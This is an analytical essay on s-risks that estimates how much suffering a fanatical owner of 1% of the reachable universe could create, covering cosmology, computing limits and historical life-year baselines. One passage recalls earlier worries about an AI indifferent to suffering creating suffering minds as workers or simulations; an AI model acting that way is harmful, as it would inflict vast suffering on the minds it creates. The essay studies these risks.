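# How much suffering a fanatical actor could create with a small share of cosmic resources

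## The claim and what it says

Writers on the long-term future often suppose that people, or the machines they build, will one day settle other star systems. A single government or AI system might end up controlling all that territory. Or rival groups might each hold part of the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that probes launched from Earth could still reach despite the expansion of space. Some of these writers worry about what would happen if one of the owners wanted other people to suffer.

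In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and colleagues (2026) write that fanatical control of "merely 1% of the accessible universe" could still result in astronomical suffering. They contrast this with the present, when the small reach of fanatical regimes is a comfort. By their count, fanatical ideologies clearly govern only three authoritarian states (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together hold about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. North Korea's government can mistreat roughly 26 million people, its whole population. An owner of galaxies with very advanced technology might not be limited to an existing population, because it could create new minds to mistreat, and their number would depend on how much matter and energy it held.

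The claim is conditional, and the 1% is an illustration, not a forecast. Althaus and colleagues think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to conquer everything, and they offer permanent control of a small part as a plausible case in between. Here *f* is the share of reachable resources that one actor controls, so 1% means *f* = 0.01.

### Suffering risks and intended suffering

The danger is usually called an s-risk, short for suffering risk, but definitions vary. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that specialises in the subject, Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean relative to the suffering one should expect in the future, or at least the part of it that our actions can affect. Other writers use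 the past as the comparison and define an s-risk as a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far.

A catastrophe can count as an s-risk by one yardstick and not by the other. Suppose the future will probably contain a million times as much suffering as the past did. A catastrophe that caused ten times the suffering of all history would be far worse than anything on record, yet it would add only one part in 100,000 to the suffering already expected. From here on, "s-risk" has the historical meaning, which at least can be applied without forecasting the whole future.

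S-risks also differ in their causes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into incidental, natural and agential risks. Incidental suffering is a side effect of other aims. Factory farming is the obvious present-day case. Producers killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020. Natural suffering occurs without anyone's intervention, as most wild animal suffering does. Agential suffering is suffering that an actor intends.

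An actor's intentions matter a good deal when its share of resources is small. An actor that wants suffering can, in principle, use its whole share to create it, while an indifferent actor's share contains suffering only where it is useful to the actor or where avoiding it would mean giving something up.

Althaus has a more general reason for concentrating on intended harm. He argues in the discussion under an earlier essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, that the more technological power agents have, the more their basic preferences determine what the universe looks like. Althaus and colleagues see an early sign of this in the fall in deaths from infectious disease and starvation since 1800. As people gain control over nature, a growing share of the remaining harm is chosen by someone.

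The historical record is more mixed than that suggests. Factory farming is a product of modern technology, and it caused an enormous increase in suffering that nobody intended. In the same discussion, Althaus says he probably worries more about incidental s-risks than most people who work on the subject. So the case for singling out fanatics has to be that an actor who wants suffering could produce far more of it from the same resources, not that other sources of suffering will fade away.

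### What makes an actor fanatical

Althaus and colleagues define a fanatical actor as a person, group or regime that is absolutely certain about facts and morals, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and is willing to use any means, including extreme violence. Nazi Germany had all three characteristics. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that the Führer was always right. The regime's ideology set "Aryans" against races it held to be inferior, and the regime built an industrial apparatus to exterminate six million Jews, along with others it classed as subhuman.

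The most dangerous cases need high levels of all three, since each does separate work. A "Bayesian Nazi", to use the authors' example, would hold vile beliefs but could still change his mind on the evidence. Someone without the hatred has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but rejects violence doesn't act on it. Fanaticism is a matter of degree on each count. (Philosophers also use "fanaticism" for a willingness to stake everything on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which is a different subject.)

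Fanatics are also distinct from sadists and psychopaths, though the groups overlap, especially among leaders. Many fanatics are ordinary people who sincerely believe in their cause and are ready to die for it. Althaus and colleagues suspect that this sincerity makes fanatics more dangerous than the other two groups at very large scales. A sadist's desires are mostly self-centred and opportunistic, and others may be able to buy him off. Someone with a moral conviction that the wicked must suffer is more likely to increase the suffering as his resources grow.

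The three characteristics, however, don't include wanting anyone to suffer. A regime could be certain, hateful and violent and still be content to expel its enemies, convert them by force or kill them quickly. Those acts are terrible, but they don't create suffering on a galactic scale. The argument needs an additional motive, and Althaus and colleagues propose fanatical retributivism, the view that a large class of people deserves extreme and even endless suffering, and that inflicting it is good.

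### Three readings of the claim

"Even 1% could be astronomically bad" can mean several things, and it is easy to accept one of them and come away believing another.

On the historical reading, a small share could contain more suffering than all the suffering on Earth so far, counted either for humans alone or for humans and animals. The comparative reading is stronger, and holds that the suffering in the small share could outweigh everything good in all the other shares combined. On the decision reading, dividing the future among rivals is a bad choice because of what a fanatical owner might do with its share.

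An example from Althaus and Gloor shows how far apart the three readings are. They imagine a future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones. They use the example to make a different point, that an outcome can be an s-risk without being much of an existential risk, the standard term for a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.

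About 10^11 humans have ever been born. The unhappy population in the example is a hundred trillion times larger, so if those beings suffer comparably to humans, the historical reading is true by an immense margin when only human suffering is counted. If animal suffering is counted too, the answer depends on how many creatures are included (there have been a great many insects) and how much weight each gets.

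The comparative reading fails on the same numbers, at least under most ways of weighing happiness against suffering. With ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one, the bad outweighs the good only if one unhappy life counts for more than ten billion happy ones. Some people accept this, and some go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. But they need a moral argument for it, because the number of victims alone doesn't show that the bad outweighs the good.

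Suppose that this future is the result of an agreed division, and that the alternative was a fight for control of everything. Suppose the fanatics had one chance in a million of winning that fight, and would have filled the universe with 10^35 unhappy beings if they won. The expected number of unhappy beings from the fight is then 10^29, ten thousand times as many as from the division. Even someone who cared only about preventing suffering should prefer to divide, so the decision reading is false here as well. These odds are invented, and a different alternative could reverse the result. For example, a peaceful way to settle the universe that gave the fanatics no room for cruelty would be much better than the division.

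### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from a small share to the danger of division has five steps:

1. A small share of the reachable universe is physically huge.
2. Its resources can support minds that suffer.
3. A fanatical owner would use them for that purpose.
4. What happens in the other shares does not compensate.
5. So dividing the universe among rivals, fanatics included, is dangerous.

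The historical reading needs the first two claims, about size and about minds, and it also needs the third to say "would" rather than "could". The claim about size rests on astronomy, and even 1% of the reachable universe contains millions of galaxies. The claim about minds is more contentious. The largest estimates of future populations assume that minds can run on computers, and the *Beginner's guide* acknowledges that whether such minds could suffer is philosophically controversial. If only biological creatures can suffer, fewer beings could suffer in total, but a civilisation spread across galaxies could still contain vastly more such creatures than Earth ever has.

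The historical reading is the easiest to defend because it holds despite large errors in nearly every estimate behind it, including how much a fanatic would devote to cruelty. A fanatic who owned 1% of the reachable universe and devoted a thousandth of that share to punishment would be using one part in 100,000 of the whole, which might still be enough to exceed all past suffering.

Physical size provides most of the support for the historical reading but none for the comparative reading, because a larger universe enlarges the fanatic's 1% and the other 99% in the same proportion. The comparative reading instead needs the claim about minds, a strong version of the claim about use, and above all the claim that the other shares don't compensate. The claim about use must be strong because the case is much weaker if the fanatic uses only a thousandth of the share for cruelty than if they use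 all of it. The other shares could fail to compensate because their owners do little good with them, or because suffering might weigh more than flourishing.

The decision reading requires the claims about minds and use. It also requires showing that some available alternative to division would turn out better, which the listed steps don't do. "Dangerous" is a comparison, so without that alternative, calling division dangerous doesn't justify "don't divide". Once a better alternative is shown, the fourth step becomes optional. A division could do far more good than harm overall and still be the wrong choice if a slightly different settlement would have kept nearly all the good and prevented the cruelty.

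Althaus and colleagues endorse the historical reading, or something close to it. Their evidence on use includes a survey about eternal punishment. They are more guarded about the decision. They warn that a system of broad sovereignty could give fanatics unchecked power inside their own domains, but they also see weaknesses in pooled decision-making. They deny that fanatics must be disempowered at any cost, since trying to do so could itself start a conflict. Their preferred safeguard is a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering, which would allow some kinds of division.

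### Where the idea came from

Althaus and Gloor credit Brian Tomasik, who wrote *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in 2013, with essentially coining the term s-risk. Their essay contains an early version of the small-share argument, that even if only a small portion of cosmic resources went to purposes that involve suffering, the harm would be enormous. They mainly had in mind resources owned by an AI system that was indifferent to suffering and might create suffering minds as workers, or in simulations, for the slightest benefit to its goals. The 2026 paper focuses instead on human-controlled futures in which dangerous ideologies win, which their essay mentions only briefly.

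The idea of deliberately sharing out the universe comes from a separate source, the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). In it, the philosopher William MacAskill described a "long reflection", a period of perhaps a million years in which a secure civilisation would work out what is valuable before committing itself. He suggested that one way to set this up would be to give each person alive, in round numbers ten billion people, a ten-billionth of the universe, "maybe that's a thousand galaxies each or something", and let them trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good.

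Even then, he wasn't sure that anyone could enforce the division far into the future. He also wasn't sure it was the best process, because if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it. He hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. In the passage he doesn't consider owners who refuse to reflect, or who want their galaxies in order to punish somebody. But an equal split would give such people a share in proportion to their numbers, and Althaus and colleagues put fanatics, very roughly, at 6 to 12% of the world's population. On that estimate, the 1% in their own claim is on the low side.

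They also write that MacAskill "seems now more pessimistic" about such proposals, a change they infer from his March 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. By their account, he still discussed trade in the interview, but he also raised the risk that agents might alter their own preferences to strengthen their bargaining position, for instance by coming to value suffering.

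## How many stars and how much computation a small share holds

If ten billion people split the reachable universe equally, each would get about two galaxies. This count is more careful than MacAskill's offhand guess of a "thousand galaxies each", which was several hundred times too high. A 1% share of the reachable universe would be a hundred million times larger than one person's equal share.

### Why most galaxies are out of reach

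Gravity holds stars together in galaxies, and many galaxies together in groups and clusters. The space between the groups is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) works out what this means for travel, using cosmologists' standard model, in which the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

A light beam that leaves Earth today has to cross space that keeps growing in front of it. It helps to track the beam on a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. At first the beam covers one light-year of the map each year. Once distances have doubled, it covers only half a light-year a year, then a quarter, and so on. Its total progress is

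R = c ∫ dt / a(t), summed from today into the endless future,

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of cosmic distances at time t compared with today's. Because a(t) ends up growing exponentially, the sum is finite. It comes to about 16.5 billion light-years. Nothing travels faster than light, so no probe that leaves from now on can reach a galaxy that is farther away than that today.

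The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light-years measured the same way, but fewer than 5% of its galaxies are still within reach. Ord complains that many discussions treat the observable universe as the limit for everything, including travel. Using that limit to divide up future resources overstates the total about twentyfold.

The limit also depends on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the acceleration. The standard model assumes that its density never changes. The number of reachable galaxies would still be finite if dark energy were somewhat different. But some kinds would remove the limit, and others would eventually tear galaxies apart, leaving a civilisation much less time. When Ord wrote, measurements put the key parameter within about 10% of its standard value, which didn't rule out these alternatives.

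### How many galaxies remain

Ord estimates that there are 0.0009 galaxies in each cube of space a million light-years on a side. That gives about 17.5 billion galaxies within the limit, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. He puts the number of stars in them between 10^21 and 10^23, with an average mass about half the Sun's. *A Map of the Universe*, an earlier paper on cosmic distances, estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, which is within Ord's range.

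Those numbers assume travel at the speed of light, but probes would be slower. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* how many galaxies probes could reach at three lower speeds. The table lists their results beside Ord's limit and divides each total in two ways.

| Speed of the probes | Galaxies within reach | A 1% share | An equal split among ten billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
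| Speed of light (Ord) | 20 billion | 200 million | 2 galaxies each |
| 99% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 4.13 billion | 41 million | 1 galaxy for every 2 or 3 people |
| 80% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 762 million | 7.6 million | 1 galaxy for every 13 people |
| 50% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 116 million | 1.2 million | 1 galaxy for every 86 people |

The drop from the first row to the last is steeper than speed alone would produce. Ord calculates that a craft that keeps up half the speed of light gets half as far as light does, so it can reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure is some twenty times lower, for two reasons. Their probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts, which halves the distance and cuts the volume by a factor of about eight. They also count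 only "bright" galaxies, of which they put 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord counts 400 billion galaxies there. Most of the gap therefore comes from assumptions about the spacecraft, and a civilisation whose probes stopped along the way to speed up again could reach many more galaxies than the bottom row shows.

Each of the three speeds assumes a different rocket for slowing the probe at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a probe carrying a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. A fission rocket could stop it from 50% of light speed, a fusion rocket from 80% and an antimatter rocket from 99%. None of this hardware exists, but the launches would take little energy for a civilisation that could collect most of the Sun's light. Fusion rockets would need the most energy, and even then six hours of that supply would launch two probes towards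 every galaxy in range. If the machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launches would take 11,400 years of that supply, which is still short compared with journeys that last billions of years.

### Delay and rival civilisations

Waiting costs surprisingly little. About three galaxies slip out of reach each year, by Ord's estimate, but there are so many that a delay of a million years loses only about 0.02% of them. The long reflection that MacAskill described would therefore be cheap in galaxies, whatever its other problems. A delay of a billion years loses about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%. After 150 billion years even light could no longer cross from our Local Group to the next group of galaxies, and whoever lived here would have the Local Group's 55 or so galaxies and nothing else. (Its neighbours would be equally cut off, and so beyond anyone's power to police.)

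Other civilisations could make a much bigger difference, because the counts above assume that no other civilisation is competing for the territory. In *Alien Civilizations, UFOs, and the Future of Humanity*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the economist Robin Hanson describes a universe in which a few civilisations expand for a few billion years and then meet. If ours spread at nearly the speed of light for three billion years before it met its neighbours, it would hold about 80 million galaxies, less than half a percent of Ord's total, and a 1% share would be about 800,000 galaxies.

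A craft needs only about 0.2% of light speed to escape the Milky Way. But even if nobody ever reached another galaxy, a 1% share would include about 2.5 billion of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars.

### What a share amounts to

Of 20 billion galaxies, a share of *f* = 0.01 is 200 million, containing 10^19 to 10^21 stars. If fanatics make up 6 to 12% of the population, as Althaus and colleagues very roughly estimate, an equal split per person would give them 1.2 to 2.4 billion galaxies.

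MacAskill's figure of a thousand galaxies per person would require ten trillion galaxies. That is 500 times Ord's figure for the reachable universe, and even the whole observable universe would supply only about 40 per person at present. Some counts are larger, partly because astronomers see distant galaxies as they were long ago, and these counts include many that have since merged. MacAskill's proposal does not depend on the number.

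Galaxies are an awkward unit for measuring a share because they vary so much in size. Two dwarf galaxies contain far fewer stars than two like the Milky Way. Surveys may also have missed many small, faint galaxies. If so, Ord points out, the true count is higher but the average galaxy is smaller and fainter.

Energy is a better measure. Ord puts the combined light of the reachable universe at about 4 × 10^46 watts, the output of 10^20 Suns. It has about 2 × 10^21 stars, but most are dimmer than the Sun. *A Map of the Universe* gives an average brightness in blue light of about a twentieth of the Sun's, which also works out to 10^20 Suns. A 1% share therefore has the power of about 10^18 Suns.

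### From starlight to computation

Energy limits how much computing an owner can do, and so how many digital minds it could run. The calculation starts with one star.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, nearly all of which escapes into space. To catch it, Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart and turning about half of its mass into a swarm of mirrors that orbit the Sun and focus light onto power stations. The idea goes back to the physicist Freeman Dyson, and such structures are often called Dyson spheres or swarms. Each finished collector supplies energy to mine and launch more material, so the work speeds up. They calculate that the job would take 31 years if it started with one square kilometre of solar panels, with most of the planet taken apart in the last four years. They assume that a third of the light becomes usable power.

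A computer turns the energy it uses into heat. In space, the only practical way to lose that heat is to radiate it from a surface, and a cool surface radiates slowly. At 300 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), roughly room temperature, a square metre radiates about 460 watts. A sphere that radiated the Sun's whole output at that temperature would have to be about 1.7 times as wide as Earth's orbit. If the computers filled a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, they would run at about 630 kelvins, and computing takes more energy at higher temperatures.

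The physical reason for this is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Before erasure, a bit of memory might hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it certainly holds a 0. The memory has become more orderly, so its entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of something else has to rise by at least as much. If the computer does this by warming surroundings at temperature T, it has to spend at least

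E = kT ln 2.

At 300 K, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing the Sun's output by this number gives about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second. If the collectors are only a third efficient, the result is about 4 × 10^46, a difference that hardly matters at this level of precision.

### Why the published figures are so far apart

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which made this kind of calculation well known, used a lower figure of 10^42 operations per second per star. Bostrom took this figure from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury about giant computers that run on starlight. He applied it to the Virgo Supercluster, our local collection of galaxy clusters, which has about 10^13 stars, giving a total of 10^55 operations per second. He considered only the supercluster because it was big enough to make his point, and he noted that a larger region is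 more likely to include territory that aliens settle first.

*How big is the cosmic endowment* (Bostrom 2014), an extract from the book *Superintelligence*, later estimated that all the stars probes could reach would support at least 10^85 operations over the whole future. Multiplying the Landauer rate of 10^47 operations per second per star by 10^20 stars and 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years of starlight, gives this figure.

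Part of the gap between 10^55 and 10^85 arises because the first is a rate for one supercluster and the second is a total for everything within reach. But the figure per star also rose by a factor of 100,000 because the two estimates use different assumptions about hardware. Bradbury's design performs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per joule, while the Landauer limit at 300 K would allow more than 10^20 erasures per joule.

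Present hardware is far behind both. AI chips perform about 10^12 arithmetic operations per joule at 16-bit precision, and several times as many with shorter numbers. That seems to leave room for an improvement of several hundred million times, though the comparison overstates the room a little, because an ordinary chip erases many intermediate bits each time it multiplies two numbers.

Temperature is another source of disagreement. Cooling a computer from 300 K to 30 K would cut the energy needed for each erasure to a tenth, but the heat a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so the radiators would need ten thousand times the area. At a kilogram per square metre, the radiators for one Sun-like star would weigh more than four Jupiters. Materials could easily run out before energy does. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković,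 2017) lists the matter within reach at 99% of light speed as about 85% dark matter and 14% thin gas between the galaxies. Stars account for less than 1%, and planets, asteroids and other solid matter, which are the easiest to build with, for about 0.001%.

A reversible computer could avoid erasures by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to its starting state. The Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for those steps because they erase nothing. Sandberg and colleagues point out that such a machine would still need energy to clear memory before using it and to correct errors, which will occur over billions of years. But nobody knows how many useful steps an advanced civilisation could perform per erasure, so the limit on erasures doesn't set a firm limit on computation.

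Black holes are another possible source of energy besides starlight. A star gives off less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its life. According to Ord, matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. An owner able to feed stars into black holes might therefore get more than fifty times as much energy from them. It would also lose very little by arriving after the stars had burned for billions of years.

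Estimates involve so many choices that they can be very far apart without contradicting each other. A commenter under Bostrom's extract cites an upper bound of 1.35 × 10^120 operations, which the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman derived from the accelerating expansion of the universe. That is about 10^35 times Bostrom's total, which is a lower bound based on machines that people have at least sketched. The higher figure is a limit that the laws of physics impose on any machine, and the true number could be almost anywhere between the two.

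### Waiting for a colder universe

One proposal for getting more computation out of the same resources is to wait about a trillion years before using them. Sandberg and colleagues suggested this as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. The aliens may be aestivating, which means lying dormant, as some animals do through a hot summer.

In the Landauer formula, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature, T. The coldest available heat sink is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 K. This radiation cools exponentially as space expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a minimum of roughly 3 × 10^-30 K. A joule could then power about 10^30 times as many erasures as it can today, so the mass of Earth alone could power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would now.

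The practical gain would be smaller. Below about 10^-8 K, quantum effects become the main source of errors, which further cooling doesn't reduce. Shedding heat also becomes very slow. In the version they consider more realistic, a civilisation gathers the matter of a single supercluster and computes with it at 10^-8 K for more than 10^44 years, using about as much power as one large present-day power station. It performs 10^93 erasures, a hundred million times Bostrom's total for all the reachable stars.

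If this is right, how long an owner waits could matter more than the size of its share. In Ord's example, a billion galaxies that have to finish their work while the universe is still fairly warm may do only about as much computation as a single galaxy that waits 500 billion years. The usual assumption that 1% of the resources means 1% of the computation would then hold only if all the owners waited equally long. A fanatic who held 1% and waited could do far more computation than neighbours who used the other 99% early.

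In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson reply that there is no reason to wait, at least for a very long time. They accept Landauer's formula, but object that it gives the energy needed to push entropy into surroundings at temperature T, and a computer can put its entropy somewhere else.

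Suppose a civilisation has two large bodies of matter, one hot and one cold. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, and use the engine to clear a computer's memory by moving the entropy into the colder body. This works until the two bodies reach the same temperature. If the machinery is ideal, the number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues describe the real resource as negentropy, the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could be. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory, whether today or in a trillion years.

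Today's universe is very far from thermodynamic equilibrium, with hot stars, cold planets and unburned fuel everywhere. A civilisation could therefore start computing at once without reducing how much it could compute later, provided it kept the entropy inside matter that it controlled. Waiting would help only after it had taken over all the matter it could get and brought it all to a single temperature. In their own model, as in that of Sandberg and colleagues, a colder background would then allow more erasures, in proportion to 1/T. They suggest the civilisation could delay reaching that point by enclosing some of the background radiation and using it as another cold body.

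Their reply seems right about the thermodynamics, but it only removes the reason to sit idle first and doesn't rule out the enormous totals. It also does little for a civilisation that runs warm computers around its stars and lets the heat escape into space, because that entropy goes straight into the background while disposing of it still takes a lot of energy. By their account, such a civilisation would waste most of the computation its share could have supported. It is unclear how much a more careful owner could gain. Ord treats the trillionfold and larger multipliers as upper bounds, since hardware may never work reliably at such temperatures, and Bennett and colleagues doubt that even the final incentive to wait would remain in a more realistic model of the universe.

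### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below leave out waiting, reversible computing and black-hole power, all of which could raise them. The low case assumes present-day AI chips and collectors with one-third efficiency. The middle case is Bostrom's 2003 figure, and the high case is the Landauer limit at 300 K, counting each erasure as one operation. The last column shows each estimate multiplied by 10^18, the number of Suns that would match 1% of the starlight in Ord's reachable universe. If probes coasted at half the speed of light, the figures in that column would be about 100 times lower.

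| Estimate | Operations per joule | Operations per second from one Sun-like star | Operations per second from a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: current AI chips | 10^12 | 10^38 | 10^56 |
| Middle: Bostrom's 2003 figure | 3 × 10^15 | 10^42 | 10^60 |
| High: Landauer limit at 300 K | 3 × 10^20 | 10^47 | 10^65 |

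## Comparing a small share with all suffering so far

There is no unit for suffering, so comparisons with the past usually count years of life. This overstates how bad the past was, because it counts every year anyone has lived as a year of suffering, including the happy ones. It therefore sets a stricter test than necessary for the claim that a small share of cosmic resources could produce more suffering than all of history. To pass, the share would have to support more years of unbroken misery than all the years anyone has lived so far.

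### Human history in years

About 117 billion people have been born, according to a widely used estimate in the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* The estimate assumes a population size at a series of dates since 190,000 BC, steady growth between those dates, and a birth rate for each period, starting at 80 births a year per 1,000 people. The bureau has no data for more than 99% of that time, and almost half of the births fall before AD 1. Still, two simple calculations in Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which use other methods and older data, give similar totals of 93 billion and just over 140 billion.

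Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, multiplied the births in each period by life expectancy at the time. They got a total of 3.7 trillion years of life, including the years that people now alive have left. The main uncertainty is how long prehistoric people lived. PRB assumes an average of about ten years, which would lower the total to 2.5 trillion. Fabiano and Clare think ten years is far too low, because life expectancy in known hunter-gatherer societies is over 30.

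Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) adds up the population year by year, starting only in 50,000 BC, and gets 1.65 trillion person-years. MacAskill, in *The Case for Longtermism*, puts the figure at around four trillion. A round figure of 3 × 10^12 person-years is within a factor of two of all these estimates.

Only part of that time was miserable. MacAskill estimates that people spent over 1% of it suffering from malaria or smallpox, which is some 40 billion years for those two diseases. Fabiano and Clare estimate, very tentatively, that people lived nearly a quarter of all life-years in slavery. (They print this as 850 million life-years, but they must mean billion, since a quarter of 3.7 trillion is about 900 billion.)

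### Animals and how much they count

Animals have lived far more years in total than humans have. Brian Tomasik's *How many wild animals are there*, published on Reducing Suffering, puts the number of fish at 10^13 to 10^15 or more, and the number of wild land vertebrates at 10^11 to 10^14. If 10^15 vertebrates had been alive at every moment for half a billion years, they would have lived 5 × 10^23 years in total, more than a hundred billion times the human total.

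The numbers are larger again for arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined measurements from about 500 sites and estimated that the world's soils hold 10^19 arthropods, give or take a factor of two. They found that mites and springtails, tiny soil animals that are not insects, make up more than 95% of the total, although people often quote 10^19 as the number of insects alive. Arthropods that live above ground add little to the count.

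Insects descend from an ancestor that lived about 480 million years ago, according to Live Science's *How many species of insects are there on Earth?* Multiplying 10^19 animals by 4.8 × 10^8 years gives about 5 × 10^27 animal-years. This assumes that soils were always as crowded as they are now, which is probably too high for the earliest periods. It also excludes marine arthropods, which Tomasik puts at 10^18 or more, and nematodes, microscopic worms that outnumber all other animals and that he puts at 10^20 to 10^22.

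No one knows whether these animals feel anything, or how much a year of a mite's life should count relative to a year of a human's. Counting them equally is the extreme case. Tomasik calculates that a dust mite's brain is about 2 × 10^-8 cubic centimetres. A human brain is about a hundred billion times larger. Weighting by brain volume would cut the arthropod total from 5 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^16 human-equivalent years, though he warns that mites probably have smaller neurons and do much more with each one. Even the lower figure is nearly 20,000 times the human total. If arthropods feel nothing, vertebrates make up nearly all of the baseline.

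So the human baseline is known to within a factor of about two, while the animal baseline could be off by a factor of a hundred billion. Anyone making a comparison with "all suffering so far" has to specify which baseline they are using.

### How much computation a human mind needs

To convert a share's operations per second into minds, one has to know how many operations a human mind would take.

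Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One counts the signals passing between neurons and estimates the arithmetic needed to model them. Another starts with the computing power needed to roughly match one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most roughly 7 × 10^21 bits a second under the Landauer limit.

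Carlsmith finds it plausible that a computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second to match the human brain, and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. He puts the chance that it would need more than 10^21 at under 10%, but stresses that the science is far from settled. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues for 10^21 and calls even that an underestimate. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to Dettmers, treats the amount of computation that brain-like algorithms need as an open question. It points out that today's brain-inspired programs may need so much partly because nobody has yet put industrial-scale effort into making them efficient.

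Carlsmith estimates how much computing power a machine would need to do the brain's tasks, such as solving a software problem or reviewing a scientific paper, assuming it had the right software, which may be very hard to write. A machine that felt what a person feels might need more, if feeling depends on details of the brain that don't affect its output. A mind built only to suffer might need less, because it wouldn't have to do such tasks. Below, one brain-equivalent means 10^15 operations per second.

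### One star against all of history

At the 10^12 operations per joule of current AI chips, a brain-equivalent would draw 1,000 watts. This is fifty times what a living brain uses, so the calculation doesn't assume hardware more efficient than nature's. If collectors caught all of the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts and wasted nothing, they would power about 4 × 10^23 brain-equivalents. (Collectors that were only a third efficient would triple all the times below.)

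Together, these minds would live through 4 × 10^23 person-years every year. The human total is 3 × 10^12, and

3 × 10^12 ÷ (4 × 10^23 per year) = 7.5 × 10^-12 years,

or about a quarter of a millisecond. Nobody could feel anything in so short a time, so it makes more sense to put the result the other way round. Every second, minds around one star would accumulate about 4,000 times as many person-years as the whole human past.

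The same division for the animal baselines gives much longer times.

| What counts as the past | Years of life, weighted | Time for one Sun-like star to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 3 × 10^12 | A quarter of a millisecond |
| Land arthropods, weighted by brain volume | 5 × 10^16 | 4 seconds |
| Vertebrates, equal weight | 5 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Land arthropods, each counting a thousandth as much as a human | 5 × 10^24 | 12 years |
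| Land arthropods, equal weight | 5 × 10^27 | 12,000 years |
| Nematodes at Tomasik's highest number, equal weight | 5 × 10^30 | 12 million years |

A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a single one would last far longer than even the last row requires. Counting only true insects would cut the 12,000 years to about 600.

### Which number could overturn the result

The estimate of how much computation a brain requires affects the result more than any other technical input. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 operations per second, the star would match the arthropod total at equal weight in 120 years. At the top of the range, it would need 1.2 million years. At Dettmers's estimate of 10^21, it would need 12 billion years and would burn out first, though it would still pass the human total in four minutes. Better chips would shorten these times. At the Landauer limit,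 with 10^15 operations per second per brain, the star would match the arthropod total in about 25 minutes.

If the fanatic has a 1% share, or 10^18 Suns, instead of one Sun, none of these changes comes close to reversing the comparison. Suppose that a brain needs 10^21 operations per second, that nematodes number 10^22 and each counts as much as a human, and that collectors waste two-thirds of the light. Suppose too that slow probes reach only a hundredth as much starlight, and that the fanatic devotes only a thousandth of the share to cruelty. The resulting suffering would still exceed the nematodes' total in less than four years.

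One could go further and count every cell that has ever lived. Carleton University's *How much life existed on Earth* reports an estimate of at least 10^39, nearly all of them microbes. If each cell counted as a full year of human suffering, a 1% share at current chip efficiency and 10^15 operations per brain would match the total in about a day.

Plausible errors in the astronomy, the chip efficiency or the estimate of past suffering are therefore too small to reverse the comparison. A factor of zero would reverse it, and there are two places where one might arise. The fanatic might want to punish only people who already exist, or computations might be unable to suffer at all.

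### Whether a computation can suffer

The usual argument that silicon can feel pain comes from functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn grabs attention, produces distress, and makes the creature try to escape and avoid the same thing later. Neurons happen to play that role in humans. If silicon played the same role, with the same internal connections between states, it would be in pain too.

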